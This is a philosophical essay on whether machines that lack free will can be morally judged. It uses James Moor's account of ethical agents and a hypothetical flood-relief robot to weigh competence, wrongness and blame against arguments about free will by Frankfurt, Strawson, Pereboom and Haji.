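# Can Machines Without Free Will Be Judged Morally? The Evidence of Their Decisions and Their Justifications

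## What is being asked, and what did James Moor propose?

Machine ethics is the study of whether machines can make ethical decisions and how anyone could tell whether they make them well. James Moor, who joined the philosophy faculty at Dartmouth College in 1972 and died in 2024, was one of the first to write about it. Dartmouth describes him as a pioneer of computer and AI ethics in *Remembering James Moor, Trailblazing Scholar in the Philosophy of Computing*. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) gives the example of a robot that distributes aid after a hurricane. He was thinking of Katrina, which destroyed much of New Orleans in 2005. He judged the human relief effort incompetent because the people running it had handled information and supplies badly. Computers are very good at tracking large amounts of information, so a robot might get help to people sooner.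 It would also have to decide whom to help first, and he thought it might do that more competently and fairly than people do.

Suppose such a robot sends its first boats to a hospital and leaves a nursing home until the morning, and some of the residents die. If a relief official had done this, the families would demand her reasons, and they would blame her if those reasons were poor. The robot only did what its construction and the reports it received caused it to do. Blaming it seems unfair, and praising it seems pointless if the hospital was the right place to start. But the decision was still good or bad, and people will want to know which before they put the same robot in charge of the next flood response.

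Some of the difficulty comes from the word "choice", which has two senses. In the weak sense, to choose is to weigh several options and select one, as the robot does when it compares the hospital with the nursing home. In the strong sense, a choice is a selection made with free will, the control over one's actions that a person needs to deserve praise or blame for them. Philosophers disagree about what that control consists of. The machines discussed here can choose in the weak sense but, by assumption, not in the strong sense.

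Someone is morally responsible for an action when others can properly praise or blame her for it. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, an essay from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, ties responsibility to attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Resentment can be appropriate towards a person who punches you, but not towards a cat that bites you. The essay's author believes that computers can never be proper targets of such attitudes, and worries that nobody could be held responsible for a computer's original decision. Moor focused mostly on moral competence instead, meaning the ability to reach good ethical decisions reliably within a stated area. He thought people could investigate a robot's competence without first settling whether the robot deserves anything.

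### Do computers make decisions at all?

One might object at the outset that computers don't decide anything, and so can't be competent at deciding. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, answered this objection by separating two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means only selecting something, whatever came before. Someone who is told to pick any card during a card trick and simply takes one has decided in this sense. In the broad sense, it also includes investigating the possible courses of action, evaluating them, and selecting one on the basis of that evaluation. A person playing checkers decides in the broad sense, which is more or less the weak sense of "choice". The objector can then concede that computers decide in the narrow sense, as a coin does when tossed to settle a matter, but deny that they ever decide in the broad sense.

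Moor replies with the example of A. L. Samuel's checkers program. Nobody knew a procedure that would guarantee a win or a draw, and exploring every path through a game would have meant considering something like 10<sup>40</sup> choices of moves, so the program could not calculate the right answer. It looked a few moves ahead, much as people do, and scored the positions it might reach using a polynomial, a sum of weighted terms that each stood for a feature of how the pieces were arranged. Over many games, some of them against itself, the program altered the weights and tried out different terms from a stockpile. It played poorly at first and improved until, in Moor's telling, it beat a human champion.

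The machine analyses a situation, finds out what it can do, evaluates the options and selects one, and Moor saw no reason not to call this a decision. Its use of arithmetic does not change this, since a human player could choose moves with the same polynomial, only far more slowly.

People often choose what to eat or wear with no idea why they chose it, and they make complicated driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. If people's awareness of their own deciding can vary from full to none, then such consciousness cannot be essential to deciding.

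Moor also answered the objection that humans make the decisions and merely use computers to do it. He said this confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them, which requires the right position and authority. Many people have the ability to make a United States president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election. Voters use a president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. Whether the aid robot had the ability would depend on the machine, but a relief agency would have to grant it the power and could refuse. Moor insisted on the point because delegating decisions means delegating control, and people who think of computers as mere instruments are liable to overlook how much control they have given away.

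Free will plays no part in this argument. It shows at most that computers can choose in the weak sense.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

Samuel's program makes decisions, but a game of checkers has no moral consequences. In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, Moor (2006) distinguished four kinds of ethical agent to explain what would make a machine's decisions count as ethical decisions. He illustrated the four kinds again in 2007 and in a 2009 magazine article, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

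An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time, and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar are too, because they reduce the demand for enslaved boys to ride the animals. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. For example, a cash machine is designed to pay out the right amount, and an aircraft carries a device that warns the pilot when the ground is near. Neither label implies praise. If a virus takes over a personal computer and makes it send spam to thousands of people, the computer is an implicit *un*ethical agent.

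An *explicit ethical agent* identifies the ethical considerations in a variety of situations, weighs them and decides what should be done. When principles conflict, it works out a resolution that fits the facts. Moor said that such an agent acts *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. The cash machine acts according to a rule of honest dealing without consulting it. Moor counted the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories as fictional examples of explicit agents because they consult the three laws of robotics, though he thought the laws a poor system of ethics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, which, taken literally, might oblige a household robot to leave its owner and travel the world preventing injuries. The definition does not require an explicit agent to be conscious or free. Moor even allowed that it might only act *as if* it had general principles,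 and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree.

Like an explicit agent, a *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements about many kinds of situation and can often justify them. It also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something), which an explicit agent need not have. Normal adult humans are the standard case. In these terms, the question is whether a machine that lacks free will, and so can be an explicit agent but never a full one, can be judged morally.

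Moor deliberately chose explicit agents as the goal. He thought implicit agents were too modest a goal, because machines that work with less and less supervision will meet situations that a built-in reflex does not cover. He also thought full agents were too ambitious, at least for the time being. Whether a robot could become one is speculative, and research on robot ethics can proceed without an answer. Explicit agents are sophisticated enough to matter in practice and, as Moor remarked, "not so sophisticated that they might never exist". He replied separately to the worry that nobody can act ethically without free will. His classification is still discussed, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its usefulness to regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

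Moor left open how a machine would acquire its ethical knowledge. Programmers might write a large script that selects and processes the relevant information, or the knowledge might emerge from training a neural network or from simulated evolution. In 2009 he guessed that the hand-written script was perhaps the best way. The machines that now give moral verdicts and reasons on request are language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to produce text of their own.

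### How to find out whether a machine is any good at ethics

Moor developed his method for explicit agents in 1979, before he proposed the classification, and meant it for decisions in general. At the time, people held strong views about what computers would eventually be able to do. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, had written in 1958 that within the visible future machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that significant further progress was extremely unlikely. Moor thought that neither side had the evidence. He believed that a computer's ability at an intellectual activity had to be established empirically, as a person's does, and that for most activities nobody yet knew whether machines would catch up.

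The available evidence suggested that computers' abilities were very uneven. DENDRAL, a program that worked out molecular structures from mass spectrometer data, performed at the level of a human expert on certain families of molecules, but in most of chemistry computers performed at the level of a novice or below. Any useful verdict on a computer's ability therefore had to specify the task.

Moor named two kinds of evidence in a decision-maker's performance of any given task: its decision record, which is the set of decisions it has made, and the justifications it offers for them. How much weight each deserves depends on the standards that apply to the decisions. He described two extremes, with many real cases between them.

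Standards are clear when every decision can be marked correct or incorrect. Moor's example is betting on horses, where the chosen horse either wins or does not. After enough bets, preferably in a variety of situations, the bettor's record is nearly all we need to judge his competence. Whether he can explain his picks matters little if they routinely win, and a good explanation does not make up for routine losses. Justifications become important when the record is missing or there is reason to distrust it. Checkers also has clear standards, because a series of moves either leads to a win or does not. Samuel's program had beaten a champion, which was impressive, but it would have needed a long record against many sorts of opponents to establish its competence properly.

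Standards are fuzzy when some decisions are hard to mark as correct or incorrect. Choosing a career is like this for many people, and so is grading. It may be impossible to count how many of a professor's grades were "correct", but a colleague can ask why this essay got a B and that one a C, and judge the professor by the answers. As standards get fuzzier, a clear record of decisions becomes harder to compile, and the judgment depends more on the justifications.

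Moor's example of how this could work for a machine was MYCIN, a program that a group at Stanford University built to advise physicians on antibiotics for bacterial infections. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) describes some 200 if-then rules, each with a number for the strength of the inference. Under one rule, if the infection is in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile site and the organism probably entered through the gut, there is suggestive evidence (0.7, where 1 is certainty) that the organism is *Bacteroides*. The physician answered the program's questions, received a recommendation, and could ask why the program requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. The physician could therefore check the program's competence without knowing its overall record. That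 record could never be perfectly clear, because experts disagree about some treatments, but in a preliminary evaluation the experts found 75% of MYCIN's therapy recommendations acceptable.

The 75% figure matches the first evaluation of MYCIN described in *The Problem of Evaluation*, in which five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious diseases division reviewed 15 cases and approved of just under 75% of the program's performance. It measures expert opinion, not how patients responded to treatment. The reviewers knew they were assessing a computer, and there were signs that they held it to a stricter standard than a human consultant. In a later study of meningitis cases, in which reviewers did not know who had given the advice, Stanford faculty assessed under the same criteria generally scored below 75%. For Moor's purposes, the exact percentage mattered less than the fact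 that experts could evaluate a machine on questions where they did not fully agree with one another.

### From medicine to ethics

By 1979 the argument already covered decisions with a moral side. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and fierce critic of his own field, had written that computers might reach correct judicial or psychiatric decisions in some cases, but always on bases that no human being should be willing to accept. Moor replied that the standards in court and in the clinic are fuzzy, so one should examine the justifications. A computer could conceivably defend its rulings with detailed precedents or a superb philosophical theory of justice. Perhaps no computer ever will, but we would have to learn that from experience, and Weizenbaum had claimed to know it in advance.

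In 2007 Moor extended the method to ethics. One can compare a robot's decisions with human judgements about what a robot should do in the same situations, or ask the robot to justify its decisions and assess its justifications. Because the standards for ethical decisions are somewhat fuzzy and leave room for disagreement, he expected the justifications to be the best and most convincing evidence. In his 2009 article he gave the same reason more bluntly, writing that humans often disagree on questions of ethics. There he also compared the robot's decisions with those of humans, as one would when assessing a human decision-maker. He no longer mentioned what people think a robot in particular should do, and he did not comment on the change.

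In both versions, the robot's justifications must be persuasive and comparable to or better than those of good human ethical decision-makers. If they are, people can establish its competence by induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to further cases of the same sort. The conclusion covers only the area from which the cases came. If the aid robot gave excellent reasons for its priorities in one flood after another, relief workers could infer that it was competent at deciding whom to help first in floods, but nothing about its competence at sentencing burglars. Moor acknowledged that robots with ethical competence across a wide range of situations were very unlikely in the near future. He claimed only that people could in principle gather the evidence.

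Moor held that this method does not, in principle, require anyone to look inside the machine, for example by reading its program, because good enough performance is a sufficient basis for the inference. People judge one another this way all the time, knowing what goes on in another person's head only through what that person does and says. In practice, he thought inspection could be very useful. It can supply information when a justification matters and the machine cannot give one. Developers need it constantly, because a program that generally performs well may still contain hidden bugs.

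Moor was less interested in whether a computer decides on the same basis as a human, because the answer can nearly always be yes or no, depending on the description. Samuel's program, for example, resembles a human player in looking a few moves ahead but differs in using a polynomial to evaluate the board. In his view, the important question is whether the basis reliably produces decisions of a reasonable standard, along with justifications where these are relevant. A machine that made better decisions than people would very likely make them on a different basis.

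The later papers put this in terms borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can predict what a computer will do from its physical makeup, from the design of its hardware and software, or by treating it as if it acted on beliefs and desires, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance. People take this stance when they say that a word processor "thinks" they have misspelled a name, and they need not suppose that it thinks anything. Moor recommended taking the same stance towards an explicit ethical agent and asking whether, given the principles it "believes in" and its "understanding" of the facts, it makes appropriate decisions and justifies them well. The physical and design levels can also yield important evidence, but he thought that a robot's overall competence was best judged from the intentional stance.

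Moor meant the method to make people more skeptical of claims about what computers can do. He wrote that people should give no weight to "the computer says so" unless someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence, and that they should always ask exactly what that competence is supposed to be and how it has been demonstrated. For example, a company might announce that a computer has decided to lay off a fifth of the staff, when the computer only listed the fifth with the least seniority.

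Showing that a machine is competent also does not settle whether to use it. A robot might be perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she would still be justified in wanting to choose it herself. Moor thought there were some decisions computers should never make, however competent they became. He expected the argument to favour using the aid robot, because people in a disaster may be too biased or incompetent to be fair and efficient.

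## Which moral judgements require free will?

Suppose the aid robot's decision was bad. According to the reports it had that evening, there was water on the ground floor of the nursing home, where few residents could manage the stairs, while the hospital had a working generator and dry upper floors. The robot sent the first boats to the hospital anyway, and by morning eleven of the nursing home's residents had drowned. People might say that the outcome was bad, that the robot did the wrong thing, that it is incompetent at deciding whom to rescue first, or that it deserves blame for the deaths. People often make all four judgements when a human official makes such a decision, so it is easy to assume that either all of them are justified or none are.

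### Four verdicts on one decision

The deaths were bad whatever caused them, and would have been just as bad if every boat had sunk at its mooring. This judgement is about how good or bad a state of affairs is, and it can be true even if nobody decided anything, freely or otherwise.

Whether the robot acted wrongly depends on the information it had. If a clerk had swapped the two reports by mistake, sending the boats to the hospital would have been right, even though the same people would have drowned. In *Ethics, Persuasion and Truth*, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1984) describes a man who chases a terrorist down a crowded street, fails to catch him and hurts a child. If the man had a fairly good chance of catching the terrorist, we would still advise anyone to do the same. To decide whether the robot acted wrongly, we compare the two destinations using the reports. Free will has no obvious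 part in that comparison, although some philosophers argue that an act cannot be wrong unless the agent could have avoided it.

Whether the robot is incompetent depends on how it decides across many cases. One bad night is weak evidence of incompetence, because good triage nurses make mistakes too. A lack of free will seems not to matter here, and a fixed connection between the robot's reports and its decisions helps. Smart points out that if our actions happened by pure chance, we might find ourselves, to our horror, eating a toad. A robot whose decisions were similarly unconnected to its information could not be competent at anything.

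Deserving blame, by contrast, requires free will by definition, since free will is whatever control an agent must have to deserve blame. Many philosophers have thought that this control includes the ability to do something else. Blame also requires more than causing harm. The robot certainly caused some of the deaths, in the sense that a blocked drain causes a flood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguishes this causal responsibility from the capacity to understand what the relevant norms require, reason about it and control one's conduct accordingly. Only an agent with some such capacity is a candidate for blame.

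### The argument from the lack of alternatives

People who want to avoid blame often say "I had no choice" or "I couldn't help it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) interprets these excuses as appeals to a general principle, which is premise 2 of the following argument about the robot.

1. Given its construction and the reports it received, the robot could not have decided otherwise.
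2. An agent is morally responsible for what it has done only if it could have done otherwise.
3. So the robot is not morally responsible for its decision.
4. An agent is blameworthy for a decision only if it is morally responsible for it.
5. So the robot is not blameworthy for its decision.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion concerns blame alone. To show that nobody can judge the robot morally at all, one would have to add something like this:

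6. Every moral judgement of an agent or its conduct either is a judgement of praise or blame or presupposes one.
7. So nobody can properly make any moral judgement of the robot or its conduct.

Premise 6 is hard to believe. Suppose an agency puts a volunteer in charge of an evacuation after two hours of training. She does her best, but she sends the buses to the wrong district and isn't up to the job. We can say this while thinking that the blame belongs entirely to whoever appointed her. So we can judge that she acted wrongly and was incompetent without blaming her. Someone who wants to reject these judgements along with blame needs a separate argument that they require free will too.

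Premise 1 depends on the meaning of "could". Ishtiyaque Haji distinguishes two meanings in *Obligation Incompatibilism and Blameworthiness* (2021). In the strong sense, an agent could have done otherwise only if there is a possible world with the same laws of nature and exactly the same past up to that moment in which it does something else. In the weak sense, an agent could have done otherwise if it would have done something else had it wanted to. Determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future, rules out alternatives in the strong sense but leaves many in the weak sense.

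Smart thought that when people say what could have happened, they allow the starting conditions to vary a little. If he drops a china plate and it survives, he may say it could have broken, because a slightly different fall would have broken it. He would not say this of an aluminium plate. By this standard, the robot could have sent the boats to the nursing home, because it would have done so if it had weighed immobile residents against hospital patients slightly differently. A cash machine that holds only twenty-pound notes could not have paid out a ten, whatever priorities it was given.

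So premise 1 is true only in the strong sense, and the argument works only if premise 2 uses the strong sense too. Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, have traditionally replied that responsibility requires alternatives only in the weak sense. Incompatibilists deny this, and Haji says the two camps have reached an impasse.

Alternatives in the strong sense are not enough for responsibility. Suppose an engineer wires the robot to a Geiger counter, so that radioactive decay settles its close calls. Given the same past and laws of nature, the robot might now have gone to the nursing home, but nobody would think it more to blame for having gone to the hospital. Smart presents this as half of a dilemma that applies to humans too. We seem not to be free whether earlier causes fix our actions or they happen by pure chance. He concluded that the ordinary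 idea of free will probably contradicts itself, because it requires a free action to come from the agent's character but have no cause.

### Frankfurt's case against the need for alternatives

For a long time almost nobody doubted premise 2, and the two sides argued only about what "could" means. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) named the premise the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it is false in every sense of "could".

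Frankfurt begins with coercion, which seems to support the principle. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does. His responsibility depends on why he did it. If he ignores threats, he is as responsible as he would have been without this one. If the threat terrifies him so much that he forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone, he is not responsible. Frankfurt is most interested in a third Jones, who takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but acts solely on the reasons he already had. Frankfurt thinks this Jones is fully responsible, even though he would have done the same thing in any case, because coercion excuses people only when it explains what they did.

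A defender of the principle can reply that this Jones still had an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changes the example. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide otherwise, he will make Jones decide as he wishes, by threat, potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the brain. The reader can choose any method that would truly remove the alternative. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes.

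Jones could not have done otherwise, but he acted for his own reasons, exactly as he would have if Black had not been there, so Frankfurt finds it unreasonable to excuse him. Frankfurt argues that the principle is mistaken because the facts that make an action unavoidable may play no part in bringing it about. When we accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse, we take it to explain why the person acted and to mean that they did not really want to do it. He proposes instead that a person is not responsible if he did what he did *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

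The main reply is that Black has not removed every alternative. He needs some sign that Jones is about to decide the other way, and *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains the objection that Jones could have given that sign. Philosophers call this slight remaining alternative a "flicker of freedom". Frankfurt's example of a sign is a twitch of the face. It is hard to see how the mere possibility of an involuntary twitch could make Jones responsible for what he deliberately did.

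Incompatibilists such as David Widerker and Robert Kane ask a harder question about how the sign is connected to the decision. If the sign, or its absence, guarantees what Jones will decide, then something prior to the decision determined it, and an incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is responsible. If there is no such guarantee, Jones could still decide differently from what Black expects. Frankfurt partly anticipated this objection, saying that any plausible account allows an earlier phase of deciding to cause a later one, and that nothing need have determined the earlier phase. Opponents have generally not accepted this as enough, but they are themselves accused of assuming what they need to prove. Loutensock, in *Ginet's Argument Against Frankfurt Cases*, makes this accusation against Carl Ginet, who holds that Jones's responsibility depends on whether Jones could have prevented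 the sign.

If Frankfurt has refuted premise 2, the argument that relies on it no longer shows that the robot is blameless, but it doesn't follow that the robot is to blame. Black never intervenes, so one could remove him from the story without changing why Jones acted. The robot's construction and the reports it received, however, produced its decision. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), the philosopher John Martin Fischer argued that an incompatibilist can accept Frankfurt's point and still think that determinism rules out responsibility. Showing that the robot is to blame would take a further argument, which would have to examine the process that actually produced its decision.

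### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an account of that process in a 1998 book, also called *Responsibility and Control*. They thought moral responsibility is compatible with determinism even if the freedom to do otherwise is not, a position known as semicompatibilism. On their account, responsibility depends on whether the mechanism that actually led to the action responds to reasons and is the agent's own.

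For Fischer and Ravizza, a mechanism responds to reasons if it meets two conditions. First, it must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that an observer can understand. For example, someone who accepts one consideration as sufficient for changing course should also accept a stronger consideration of the same kind. Second, the mechanism must be able to act on the reasons it recognises. This condition is much weaker. The mechanism meets it if there is some possible situation in which it has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. This allows Fischer and Ravizza to hold responsible weak-willed people, who often see what they should do and don't do it.

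One could test much of this in a robot by varying the reports it receives. Would it have sent the boats to the nursing home if thirty residents had been on the ground floor? If thirty would have been enough, would forty? Does it take into account that some people cannot climb stairs, or does it always choose the nearer building? A robot that always chooses the nearer building fails, but one that changes its priorities sensibly as the moral facts change passes at least a behavioural version of the test. Determinism doesn't prevent a robot from passing, because it only fixes which reports the robot will in fact receive and what it will do with them.

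The requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own is more demanding. Fischer and Ravizza thought that people make their mechanisms their own by taking responsibility for them, usually as they grow up. A child comes to see that her choices have effects and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and this view of herself has to rest on suitable evidence. To meet this condition, a robot would need a view of itself as an agent, acquired in the right way. A program that prints "I accept responsibility" after every failed rescue has not shown that it has such a view. On this account, a machine that met all the requirements would have the control that blame requires, and it would not lack free will.

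Critics doubt that even this would be enough. Smart imagines a scientist who rewires the brain of a happy and successful poet, turning him into an equally happy and successful engineer. The engineer negligently designs a bridge, which collapses and kills people. His decision came from his own desires and character, yet Smart thought it unclear how far common sense would hold him responsible. Derk Pereboom, who believes that nobody has the free will needed to deserve blame, bases an argument on a series of such cases. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate a man's brain so that he reasons selfishly and commits a murder, while he still meets the usual compatibilist conditions. In the later cases, his selfish reasoning results from neuroscientists programming him at the start of his life, then from a strict upbringing, and finally from ordinary deterministic causes. Pereboom argues that if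 the man is not responsible in the first case, none of these changes makes him responsible.

Fischer and Ravizza can answer that a mechanism implanted by someone else is not the agent's own. But the aid robot's makers installed its priorities, so people who find Pereboom's early cases persuasive will be least willing to blame it. Compatibilists may reply that nobody chooses her upbringing either, yet we hold adults responsible. This unresolved dispute is only about blame. We can check how the robot's decisions change with the moral facts, and call it incompetent if they change badly, without settling whether the mechanism is the robot's own.

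### What remains if nobody has free will

If the sceptics are right, humans have no free will either. In *Free Will, Praise and Blame*, Smart (1961) attacked the libertarian theory that people have a free will that determinism would rule out, then asked how we should change our attitudes of praise and blame if that theory fails.

Smart's answer depends on two meanings of "praise". It can be the opposite of blame, or the opposite of what he called dispraise, and in the second sense to praise something is only to grade it. People praise a footballer's speed or a horse's temper without supposing that either chose it, and they can grade a person's kindness or honesty in the same way. Smart thought that a clear-headed person would keep grading people like this but would stop judging them as if they had had a freedom that nobody has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame*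 describes a very different, Kantian approach, on which praise and blame respond to a person as the free chooser of her deed and so recognise her dignity.

Smart still saw a use for blame as a way of influencing behaviour. In his 1984 book he compares a man who hands a charity's money to an armed robber with a secret agent who gives up his colleagues' names at gunpoint. Each does what he most wants to do in the circumstances, but censuring the agent may encourage other agents to hold out, while censuring the first man would be of no use. Smart suggests that an inability to respond to threats or to reasonable argument could serve as the test of diminished responsibility.

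On Smart's view, the robot's decision can be wrong and have a bad outcome, and the robot can be graded low for competence, but neither robots nor officials can deserve blame. Blame might still be useful for a robot that learned from rebukes, but the example makes this kind of blame look weaker than what people usually mean by the word. Samuel's checkers program changed its weights when it played badly, and nobody thinks that losing a game was a reproach to it.

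The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that usefulness was the wrong kind of basis for blame. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he starts from how people feel about one another. Someone who treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me may hurt me as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but I will resent only the second person. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show us. Moral indignation is resentment on behalf of someone else.

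Strawson distinguishes two kinds of excuse that can remove resentment. Pleas such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed" show that the person bore us no ill will on this occasion, and we continue to regard him as a responsible adult. Pleas such as "He's only a child" invite us to stop regarding him that way and to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which we see him as someone to manage, treat or train. We may fear or pity him, and we can fight him, but we cannot quarrel with him. For the robot, "The report was wrong" would be an excuse of the first kind, and "It's only a machine" is one of the second.

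Strawson did not think that determinism would give anyone a reason to take the objective attitude towards everybody. Determinism does not imply that nobody ever acts from ill will, or that everyone is deranged. We take the objective attitude towards a deranged person because he seems unfit for ordinary human relationships. We can also take it for a while towards a normal adult, to work out how to deal with him or to get relief from the strain of involvement. Neither response comes from a belief that the person's behaviour was determined. Strawson also thought that people could not give up their ordinary reactions for the sake of a theory, and that if they could, it would be rational to decide by asking what human life would gain or lose.

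A sceptic can object that people may be unable to stop resenting one another even if nobody deserves resentment. Even if this objection fails, Strawson's appeal to our deep commitment to resenting one another gives little support to blaming machines, because people have no such commitment to resenting them. His account also gives a different reason for withholding blame. If the robot has no attitudes towards the residents, it showed them neither contempt nor indifference, so resentment is misplaced, and this would be just as true if its circuits were indeterministic.

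On Strawson's view, all four verdicts still apply to a human official. If people can take only the objective attitude towards a robot, the outcome is still bad, but blame no longer applies. The judgement of incompetence fits well, since the objective attitude is for managing and training. The verdict of wrongness is also in doubt, because Strawson says that we do not regard such an agent as subject to the kind of demands we associate with moral obligation. We can say that the boats should have gone to the nursing home, but on this view we are not accusing the robot of failing in a duty.

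Pereboom is more radical than Strawson about people, because he denies that anyone is responsible in the sense that involves "basic desert". In that sense, a person deserves blame simply because she knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming her would do any good. But he keeps judgements of good and bad, so on his view a massacre is still terrible, and so is a disposition to commit one. He also allows a milder form of blame, as a protest intended to protect people, reform the wrongdoer or repair a relationship.

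In the passages that Haji quotes, Pereboom compares detaining dangerous criminals with quarantine. We may isolate the carrier of a serious disease who is not responsible for catching it, so we may also detain a dangerous person who does not deserve to suffer. But we may not treat either of them more harshly than safety requires. For the robot, this would mean taking it off flood duty until someone had corrected its priorities, which is roughly what a sensible agency would do anyway. On Pereboom's view, we can still judge that an outcome was bad or that an agent was incompetent, but no one deserves blame. He also wants to keep some way of saying that an agent ought to have acted differently, and Haji criticises this part of his view.

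### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Haji argues from the principle that "ought" implies "can", rather than from claims about blame. According to this principle, if an agent ought to do something, the agent can do it. He adds that an act is wrong for an agent exactly when the agent ought to refrain from it. An act is therefore wrong only if the agent can refrain from it. But if determinism means that nobody can ever do otherwise, then nobody can refrain from anything they actually do, so nothing anybody does is wrong.

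Haji uses this against Pereboom. Defenders of quarantine say that detention is sometimes permissible and that needless harshness never is. They also appeal to a right to protect ourselves, and Haji thinks it plausible that such rights impose obligations on other people. If determinism rules out obligation, permission and prohibition, sceptics about blame cannot rely on them.

The argument also has strange results when combined with Frankfurt's. Suppose Black is ready to make Jones steal some pears, but Jones steals them unprompted. Frankfurt would say that Jones is to blame. According to Haji, Jones could not have refrained, so he had no obligation to refrain, and his theft was neither right nor wrong. Together, these views imply that Jones is to blame for something that wasn't wrong. One could say that a person is blameworthy only if he *believes* he is doing wrong, whether or not he is.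 Haji replies that the only people to blame in a deterministic world would then be those with mistaken beliefs about wrongness, and anyone who had understood his argument could not be blamed. Haji was long sympathetic to Frankfurt's cases, but according to a review of his later book *Obligation and Responsibility* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he now sees a tension between that sympathy and his argument about obligation.

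Haji thinks the most promising reply to his argument is that obligation requires alternatives only in the weak sense. On this reply, the robot's decision can still be wrong, because the robot would have gone to the nursing home if its priorities had been different. Smart denies that obligation requires alternatives at all. It is usually pointless to tell someone that he ought to do what he cannot do, but it may still be true. In some contexts it seems natural to say that a man ought to have saved a drowning woman but unfortunately could not swim. I doubt that many people would hear this as a statement of the man's duty, since it sounds more like regret that nobody there could swim.

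In *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation*, Elzein grants that "ought" implies "can" but disputes Haji's larger claim that determinism abolishes every obligation, including those that people fulfil. Suppose the robot had sent the boats to the nursing home. It would then have been able to send them there, so the principle gives no reason to deny that it ought to have done so. To deny this, Haji needs the further principle that an agent ought to do something only if it is able *not* to do it.

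Elzein finds this further principle implausible. She could not bring herself to saw off a healthy child's arms, but she thinks it absurd to conclude that she therefore has no obligation to refrain. It can be reasonable to demand what someone will inevitably do, even though it is unreasonable to demand the impossible. Haji defends the principle partly by arguing from symmetry that obligation and wrongness should require the same kind of control. Elzein replies that inability is a good excuse for violating an important value, whereas respecting the value needs no excuse.

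Without the further principle, determinism abolishes only the obligations that people fail to meet. Elzein argues that this makes little difference in practice. In her example, Ada is alone with her rich uncle when he collapses, and she will inherit everything if she walks away without calling an ambulance. While she is deciding, she has no reason to think calling is impossible. She also knows it would be far better if he lived to look after his children. Those are her reasons to call, and a duty to call would only summarise them.

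Elzein's reply preserves moral deliberation, but not the verdict that the robot acted wrongly. She accepts that, on these assumptions, Ada will have done nothing wrong if she walks away. To say that the aid robot should have sent boats to the people it left to drown is to say that it had an obligation it didn't fulfil, and Elzein's reply gives up unfulfilled obligations. Anyone who wants to call the decision wrong, in the sense that the robot violated a duty, has to accept the weak sense of "can", as compatibilists do, or reject "ought" implies "can", as Smart does. Pereboom has suggested a more modest alternative. He distinguishes an "ought" that makes a demand on a particular agent from one that only recommends an option as better, and he keeps the second.

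According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his earlier book, *Reason's Debt to Freedom*, Haji thinks that determinism also threatens the objective reasons people have for acting, since an agent can have a reason to do something only if the agent can do it. If so, we could not even say that the robot had a reason to choose the nursing home. But as Elzein notes, Haji concedes that judgements of good and bad may still make sense in a deterministic world. That is enough for us to judge the robot's competence, provided we speak of better and worse options and leave out duties. A relief agency could still compare where the robot sent its boats in each flood with where else it might have sent them, and find that it usually picked the worse option.

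## Can a machine without free will act ethically?

If a relief agency found that its robot usually picked the better destination, it would know the robot was good at picking destinations. People usually mean more than this when they say someone acted ethically. A man who pulls his neighbours out of a flood to win a bet has done a good thing, but most people would hesitate to praise his ethics. Can a machine without free will act ethically in this fuller sense, or can it only get the right result?

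In his 2009 article, Moor granted for the sake of argument that people have free will and robots don't, then asked why acting ethically should require it. He argued that a chess program can play championship chess without free will, because it only has to be able to make the right moves in the right situations. He also argued that people often connect ethics with freedom because they think human nature is weak or base, so that we have to overcome our self-interest to act well. But engineers might build robots that resist temptation from the start, and Moor asked why such robots couldn't be "automatically more like angels than we are".

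### Is acting ethically like playing chess?

The position and the rules determine whether a chess player has won. It makes no difference whether she played for the prize money or to humiliate her opponent.

Moor's analogy works under some moral theories. If the right act is the one with the best consequences, the aid robot acts rightly whenever it sends the boats where they will do the most good, regardless of why it sends them there.

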